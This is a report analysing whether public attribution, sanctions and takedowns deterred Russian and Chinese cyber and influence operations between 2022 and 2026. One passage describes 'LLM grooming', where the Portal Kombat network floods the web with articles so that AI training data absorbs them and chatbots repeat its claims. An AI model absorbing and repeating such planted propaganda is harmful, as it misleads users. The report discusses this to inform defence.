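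Accusations of hypocrisy were common long before this. In 2014 the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, said Snowden's disclosures had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance", in a passage quoted by FireEye. The Carnegie Endowment's *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* presents American and Chinese perspectives in separate chapters, which suggests that the two sides are far apart on who may accuse whom.

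Hypocrisy makes an accusation less likely to shame its target, because shame depends on third countries taking the accuser's side. Given the Pentagon's conduct, the Philippine government has reason to hesitate before joining an American statement about foreign disinformation. Germany or Moldova may therefore be a more persuasive accuser than the United States. American hypocrisy still doesn't make an accusation false or give Russia licence to target German voters.

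China also makes accusations, such as the Xiamen police's list of alleged Taiwanese propagandists. In April 2025, police in Harbin offered rewards for three people they described as agents of the US National Security Agency and accused of attacking the Asian Winter Games. Other governments now have to choose between rival accusations, often without seeing the evidence for either.

### Attacks that never came

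Every public attribution records an operation that the threat of exposure did not deter. If that threat persuades a government to cancel an operation, outsiders normally find no evidence of the cancellation. A list of public accusations would therefore look much the same whether naming had prevented no attacks or a hundred.

It is hard to be confident either that public naming deters or that it doesn't, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?*, an NPR story, reported that Chinese cybertheft had continued through nearly five years of indictments. That shows that indictments didn't stop it, but not how much there would have been without them. Likewise, the absence of an attack on an election doesn't prove that warnings worked, because the other state may never have planned one.

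A falling number of attacks is better evidence of deterrence if someone was counting before the policy changed, as FireEye was. Even then, the count includes only the attacks defenders detect, so it can also fall because hackers have learned to hide better. Statements from inside the other government would help, and leaked files or former officials occasionally provide them, but few hackers record what they decided not to do.

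Bouwman and colleagues note that establishing causation would require an experiment in which researchers publish some indicators at random and hold back others. This is feasible for internet addresses, though network defenders might object to losing the ones held back. No foreign ministry will choose at random which states to accuse. As a more modest test, a ministry could record in advance which operation it expects an accusation to reduce, and by how much, and then publish the result.

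## What influence operations did after being named, sanctioned or disrupted

Unlike hackers, who try to leave no trace, propagandists have to publish, so outsiders can at least roughly count an influence operation's websites, posts and views before and after a government responds to it.

A response can stop an operation, make it harder to run, or reduce the number of people it reaches. Officials often treat these as the same thing. When a platform removes 10,000 fake accounts, it makes the operation harder to run if replacing them takes work, and reduces its reach if anyone was reading them. It has not stopped the operation if the operators open another 10,000 accounts the following week.

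### The Internet Research Agency after 2018

US Cyber Command's operation on the day of the 2018 midterms stopped the Internet Research Agency, reportedly for about a day. The effect of that interruption is hard to judge, partly because Facebook, acting on an FBI tip, had blocked about 115 Facebook and Instagram accounts it suspected of links to the agency just before the vote. No large campaign to discredit the results came to light, but outsiders don't know whether the agency had planned one.

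People linked to the agency soon resumed work, but less directly. In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a network that people in Ghana and Nigeria had run on behalf of individuals in Russia. That September Facebook removed accounts promoting Peace Data, a fake news site that had recruited real freelance journalists and used AI-generated faces for its invented editors.

The pressure may have made the work more expensive, because hiring go-betweens and freelancers probably costs more per post than paying staff in St Petersburg to write under false names. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, thought Russian methods had changed partly to avoid detection by platforms, but more fundamentally because American politics was already so divided that Russia no longer needed large quantities of troll content.

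The agency's parent business broke up in 2023 after its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a failed mutiny against the Russian military leadership. But one part of it, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, was still active in Germany in the autumn of 2026. Prigozhin had set up the foundation in 2021, and it publishes invented investigations of Western governments.

### Doppelgänger, 2022 to 2026

Doppelgänger has faced more kinds of response than any other operation. It began in about May 2022, and by that September Meta and the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab had both described how it worked, so its methods have been public for nearly all of its existence.

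| Date | Response | What the operators did next |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Public exposure and account removals | Kept cloning news sites |
| July 2023 | EU sanctions on the Social Design Agency | Kept running political advertisements on Meta's platforms |
| March 2024 | US sanctions on the agency and its founder | Kept using domains rented from American companies |
| September 2024 | US seizure of 32 domains | Moved to new addresses within days |
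| November 2026 | New EU listing of the agency and 24 employees | Too early to tell |

Sanctions did not reliably cut the agency off from Western companies. Check First's *Influence by Design* reports that researchers using files leaked from the agency counted more than 8,000 political advertisements it had run on Meta's platforms, and that the advertising continued after the agency was sanctioned.

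Replacing the 32 domains seized in 2024 would cost only $1,600, even at a generous $50 each. Rebuilding the chains of links that led readers from social media posts to fake articles takes more work, but platforms block such links all the time, so the operators were used to replacing them.

Still, the operation seems to have shrunk. The EEAS describes the operation's activity in 2025 as stable or slightly lower. The operators registered fewer domains that imitate real ones, did not increase their output around major events, unlike other Russian operations, and apparently stopped their usual posting on Meta's platforms. They continued much as before on X, where networks of fake accounts inflated view counts without producing real engagement.

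The decline may be the best evidence that penalties weakened an operation, but it has other possible explanations. The agency also runs a separate group of invented media brands, which published about 15 articles a week, many of them AI-generated. The best known, RRN, changed its name for a second time in December 2025 but kept its web address. The agency also began targeting Hebrew speakers and worked on Armenia's 2026 election. It may have moved staff to projects its clients now cared about more, in which case the operation shrank but the contractor's total work did not.

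Doppelgänger was still posting in German in the autumn of 2026. Alliance4Europe's *Pressure on Germany's federal government* (2026), a briefing by a European civil society group, describes posts written as if by ordinary Germans who miss cheap Russian gas. When the trial over the Nord Stream pipeline sabotage opened in Hamburg on 14 October, an account demanded an end to arms deliveries to Ukraine in a post that recorded 32,880 views. The account has since disappeared from X. The briefing's data end on 19 November, three days after the latest EU listing, which is too early to tell whether that listing had any effect.

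### Whether the agency profited from exposure

Shortly after the 2024 seizure, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and other news organisations reported on a large leak of files from the agency. The leak raised the possibility that Western responses had helped the operation by making it look important to its funders.

In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the agency misled its clients in the Kremlin as well as audiences abroad, and presented Western alarm as proof that its work mattered. Lawfare quotes his conclusion that the campaign's "biggest boost" came from "the West's own anxious coverage".

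The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency later published *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), a longer study by two Lund University researchers of more than 3,000 of the leaked documents. Pamment and Tsurtsumia conclude that Western countermeasures did not have the intended effects and that the Social Design Agency exploited them to strengthen its position. They also think some Western analysts overestimated the campaign's impact.

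The claim that the agency presented its exposure as success is therefore well supported, though Rid and the Lund researchers drew on the same leak, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It is much less clear that the sales pitch worked. The Kremlin kept the agency on, but it might have done so anyway, and the officials who oversaw the agency's work may have discounted a contractor's boasts. To show that exposure brought the agency money, researchers would need to find budgets that rose because of it.

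Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, cites the Lund study for the agency's claim that it produced about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million social media comments between January and April 2024. That is roughly 280,000 comments a day, which suggests heavy automation or exaggeration. The total also spans the US sanctions of March 2024, and a monthly breakdown could have shown whether they interrupted the work.

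If Rid is right, governments should think more about what they put in an accusation than about whether to make one. A ministry that describes an operation as vast and dangerous helps the contractor behind it claim success to its client. The contractor has less to show if the ministry publishes the evidence and adds that hardly anyone saw the posts.

### The German elections of 2026

Storm-1516 was producing a lot of material both before and after Germany attributed it to Russia in December 2025. On 31 December 2024, the United States had already sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow organisation that French investigators later linked to Storm-1516. In the year after those sanctions, according to the EEAS, Storm-1516 almost doubled its output. Its operators created five new networks with a total of 453 websites, and came to rely less on Telegram channels and more on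 paid influencers.

The EEAS figures stop at the end of 2025, so they do not cover what happened after the German attribution. The evidence for 2026 is less systematic, but it suggests that Russian campaigns escalated. In August, German security sources said that Russian-backed campaigns were escalating ahead of state elections and often targeted local rivals of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), according to Reuters' *Russia steps up disinformation before German elections, security sources say* (2026). After the votes, Meyer's study for the research centre CeMAS, *Wahlen im Visier* (2026), found that Russian campaigns, including Storm-1516, Doppelgänger and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, had targeted German state and local elections on a large scale for the first time.

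The fourth was Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, which makes short fake videos under the logos of real news outlets. DW's *Fact check* (2026) identified more than 180 of its fake posts about the elections by early August. The posts accused candidates of murder, corruption and drug use, and invented sex scandals about dozens of them. According to Julia Smirnova of CeMAS, the operation targeted candidates from every party except the AfD and the left-wing populist Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance. One target was Eric Stehr, a student standing for the Left party in Saxony-Anhalt who was little known outside the state.

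Matryoshka's posts appeared only on weekdays, so the people behind them probably work office hours. Nobody has established a definitive link to the Russian state, though Smirnova thinks it very likely that a private company is doing the work on the state's behalf. Researchers disagree about whether Matryoshka and Storm-1516 are the same operation. *Russian disinformation targets voting system and candidates in German elections* (Flannery, 2026) treats them as one, while the EEAS and CeMAS count them separately. One group has found technical links between Storm-1516 and fakes resembling Matryoshka's.

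The AfD won the Saxony-Anhalt election on 6 September, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of the fake videos because polls in August already pointed to large gains for the party. False claims of fraud circulated as people voted, and later in the month Euronews' *Wahlen in Deutschland* (2026) reported on fake videos that fed such claims. Independent observers found the Saxony-Anhalt vote well run.

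The attribution did not stop Storm-1516, but it is harder to tell whether the attribution had a smaller effect. The 2026 elections were an unusually attractive target for Russia because a party that wants better relations with Moscow had a chance of governing a German state. CeMAS and the fact-checkers were also watching closely after the 2025 campaign, whereas fake videos about a minor candidate in an earlier state election might have gone unnoticed.

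### Networks that grew after exposure

Two networks of websites expanded soon after researchers exposed them in 2024. In February 2024, French officials described Portal Kombat, a Russia-aligned group of sites that pose as news aggregators and often carry the name Pravda. According to the EEAS, Portal Kombat registered 26 new subdomains at the end of that year, some aimed at places as small as the Basque Country. By 2025 it was publishing around 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites. Paperwall, a Chinese network, later added 108 domains aimed at 40 more countries, in 15 new languages.

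Neither network seems to depend on people trusting it. Analysts suspect that Portal Kombat's operators want AI companies to collect the articles as training data so that chatbots repeat the claims, a practice known as "LLM grooming". Warning the public does little to disrupt this, because it doesn't stop web crawlers from collecting the articles. Exposure would work better if AI companies used it to exclude the sites, and a list of domains would help them do that more than a statement by a foreign minister.

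Paperwall is a similar but simpler case. Its operators fill its websites with poorly translated copies of other outlets' articles, often within hours of publication, which suggests that the process is mostly automatic. If so, adding a country requires little more than a domain and a translation setting, and exposure can do little to make expansion more expensive.

### Chinese operators after OpenAI's ban

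In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning the user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Four months later, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of banned accounts.

One group wrote comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. OpenAI thinks its operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about the dissident Li Ying, whom the user in the February report had targeted too, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They requested code to automate logins to several social media platforms. In reports they uploaded for editing, they discussed keeping backup accounts ready in case Facebook removed the ones in use, so enforcement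 made a little extra work for them.

The other group made cartoons about US tariffs and articles favourable to China. Its users used the vocabulary of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not determine which institution they worked for.

OpenAI's June report shows that banning one user in February did not keep comparable operators off ChatGPT, even though people in China must use a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) to reach it. The report is weak evidence of the ban's effect, because OpenAI does not identify any of the June users as the person it banned, and some of the activity predates the ban. The related X accounts that claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, for example, began posting in late 2025.

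Some operators may have moved to other models, but the evidence is thin. The February user's reports described local teams running Chinese open-weights models on their own machines, and OpenAI repeated in June that China's strategy for such operations emphasises them. Yet both June groups used an American model to attack American AI policy, and OpenAI could not explain why. Perhaps the local models wrote worse English, or the teams were small contractors without their own hardware. If many operators have switched, OpenAI's records would not show it, since they cover only the operators who stayed.

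Little of this work found an audience. OpenAI placed the tariffs campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from one to six by how far their material spreads beyond its starting point. The campaign stayed on one platform, and most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. The data centre campaign does not appear to have gained much genuine engagement either. Engagement was already low before the February ban, so the low reach cannot be credited to the ban.

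The Chinese network Spamouflage has kept operating despite repeated exposure since 2019. In 2025 its operators replaced clumsily edited pictures with AI videos that impersonate dissidents. According to the EEAS, one set of accounts posts a video in which a dissident appears to make false accusations, a second set sends it to government bodies, and a third calls for action against the dissident. This costs little with current tools, and the video can hurt the dissident even if almost nobody else watches it.

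### Views, engagement and people

Reach is the hardest outcome to measure because view counts, the numbers that platforms display most prominently, are also the easiest to inflate. On X, a view means that a post appeared on someone's screen. One person can account for several views, and a fake account can account for many. Many of the Matryoshka posts that DW examined had tens of thousands of views, and some had more than 100,000, but they attracted few comments or shares.

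A hoax in October 2026 was much more successful. Alliance4Europe found at least 20 posts on X, published by 10 accounts within about 17 hours, claiming that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had suffered a stroke and that a double was standing in for him. Another 52 accounts reposted them. Together the posts received 27.4 million views. CeMAS attributes the claim to Storm-1516, which had spread a false story about Merz's resignation in August.

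The most-viewed post had 4.9 million views, about 150 times as many as the Doppelgänger post about the Nord Stream trial. It came from a German-language account that French officials list as a major distributor of Storm-1516 material, and English-language accounts with large followings spread the story abroad. The EEAS considers Storm-1516 the only operation it tracked in 2025 that could draw real engagement and enter genuine public debate. Its advantage seems to come from paying people to post, which fits OpenAI's earlier finding that an account's popularity matters more than the quality of the content.

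Removing posts quickly would reduce their reach. By 20 November X had removed seven of the ten most-viewed posts about Merz, and had disabled the video in two others after a copyright complaint from the footage's owner. Most of the views had probably come in the first day or two, as they usually do on X.

Bluesky and TikTok often remove Matryoshka's videos fairly quickly, according to DW, while X told Stehr that it saw no reason to take down one of the videos about him. Operators can respond by concentrating on the platform that is slower to remove their material, as Doppelgänger's operators seem to have done when they left Meta's services but stayed on X. A fall in reach on one service is therefore a gain only if the same audience does not see the material elsewhere.

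Even an accurate count of viewers would not show how many believed the hoax. Someone who saw the claim about Merz and then watched him speak on the evening news may have trusted social media a little less afterward, without losing any trust in the chancellor.

### The EU's deterrence playbook

In its March 2026 "FIMI Deterrence Playbook", the EU's EEAS accepts that exposure alone does not stop operations. It proposes targeting the people and companies that operations depend on, such as financiers, contractors, hosting firms, advertising services and paid amplifiers. The aim is to make an operation's costs exceed its benefits, which is the condition for deterrence in the previous section's model.

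The playbook borrows the idea of a "kill chain" from the military. Analysts break an operation into stages and look for the action most likely to interrupt each one:

- **Organisation.** A state allocates money and hires contractors. Governments can sanction those involved, freeze assets and, where there is a crime, make arrests.
- **Infrastructure.** The contractors register domains, rent servers, open accounts and arrange payments. Governments can deny them services or seize equipment, and platforms can close accounts.
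- **Content.** The operators publish and amplify material. Platforms can limit its spread or stop it earning money, and public warnings can make audiences more sceptical.

The EEAS calls the whole structure a house of cards and expects the rest to fall if governments strike the right supports. Some of the evidence fits this view. EEAS analysts found a single network of fake accounts on X that had boosted both Matryoshka's videos and posts by the Chinese network Spamouflage. The accounts seemed to work from lists of posts that customers supplied. Shutting down such a supplier would inconvenience two operations from different countries at once.

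The supplier sold its services, so if it disappears, the operators can look for another seller. Removing a supplier therefore works only if replacements are scarce, expensive or unreliable. Storm-1516's influencers may be a better target. An audience takes years to build, and an influencer who lives in Europe has a bank account and a reputation to lose, unlike a programmer in Moscow. But sanctioning influencers for what they publish raises the same free speech problems as the EU's existing sanctions on commentators.

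The EEAS supports its case mostly with examples of action taken. The EU has sanctioned more than 200 people and organisations over information manipulation, under three different regimes. TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts during Moldova's 2025 election campaign. In Operation SIMCARTEL, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a criminal network responsible for 49 million fake accounts. These figures measure what governments and companies did, but they don't show how the operators' costs or audiences changed afterwards.

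One of the EEAS's examples is NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. An international police operation hit its infrastructure in 2025. In November 2026 the EU put the group on its cyber sanctions list, and researchers had recently tied it to the publication of European officials' personal details, according to Martin. The group evidently survived the police operation. It may have lost members, money or equipment, which would count as a partial success, but the published accounts don't show this.

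Meta had a similar experience in Africa, where it disrupted two campaigns in which local people worked for hire, probably for clients in Russia. After Meta first acted against them, they used fake accounts to keep going. The playbook recommends targeting intermediaries such as local freelancers, but one round of enforcement did not deter these.

Russian budgets do not suggest that influence work has become unaffordable. The EEAS expects state-controlled media to receive 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) in 2026, 7% more than in 2025. But the increase could mean either that Russia wants more propaganda or that the same amount now costs more, and most of the money goes to open broadcasting rather than to contractors such as the Social Design Agency.

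Prices for fake accounts, phone numbers for verifying accounts, and automated comments would be better evidence, since sellers advertise openly online. If prices rose after an operation like SIMCARTEL and stayed high, that would support the playbook's central claim. If they fell back within a week, governments would know that the market had plenty of other sellers. The EEAS could collect this data without persuading prosecutors or ministers to change what they do.

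In the playbook, the EEAS considers it neither realistic nor feasible to stop foreign operations completely, and hopes to make them less effective and harder to sustain. That aim is reasonable but harder to test, since an operation that continues unchanged can always be described as one that would otherwise have grown.

### What a comparison would add

Analysts can see directly whether an operation is still publishing. To judge whether a penalty made it smaller than it would otherwise have been, they need to compare it with a similar operation that was not penalized.

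Suppose a government names operation A but not operation B. Each had been publishing 100 fake videos a month. Six months later, A publishes 150 a month and B publishes 200.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, named | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| B, not named | 100 | 200 | +100 |

A published 50 fewer videos a month than one would expect from the comparison with B, even though A's output rose by half. Looking only at A would suggest that the naming failed. Conversely, if A's output fell to 80 while B's fell to 60, the fall in A would not be evidence for the policy, and might even count against it.

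Storm-1516 and Matryoshka come close to such a pair, since Germany attributed one to Russia and not the other. Both then took part in the campaigns against the state elections. But some researchers suspect that the two share a client or contractor, in which case the accusation against one may have affected the other. Comparing the number of items they produce would also be misleading, because Storm-1516 concentrates on single stories that influencers can spread, while Matryoshka produces short videos in bulk.

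Simple before-and-after figures have other problems. Governments tend to name operations when those operations are unusually active, often around an election, and activity tends to fall after an election whether or not anyone has been accused. Once exposure reveals an operation's web addresses and habits, researchers also find more of it, so the amount they detect can rise while the operation stays the same size.

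*Frontiers of Influence* (Jasper, De Cuyper and Romansky, 2026), a study of ten European countries for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, finds that the field lacks systematic analysis of which concrete countermeasures work. It notes that earlier comparisons between countries mostly explain resilience by conditions that change slowly, such as the strength of populist movements and how much people use social media. Such conditions also make it hard to test a countermeasure by comparing countries. For example, Finland's schools have taught media literacy for years, so a fall in Russian success there after a Finnish expulsion or public accusation might have little to do with either.

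Researchers could make better comparisons within a single operation. Matryoshka's operators post on X, Bluesky and TikTok, which remove the videos at different speeds. Researchers could follow the same video on all three platforms and record its views and shares until it disappeared. This would keep the content and timing constant, although the platforms' audiences differ and operators may put more effort into X because their posts last longer there.
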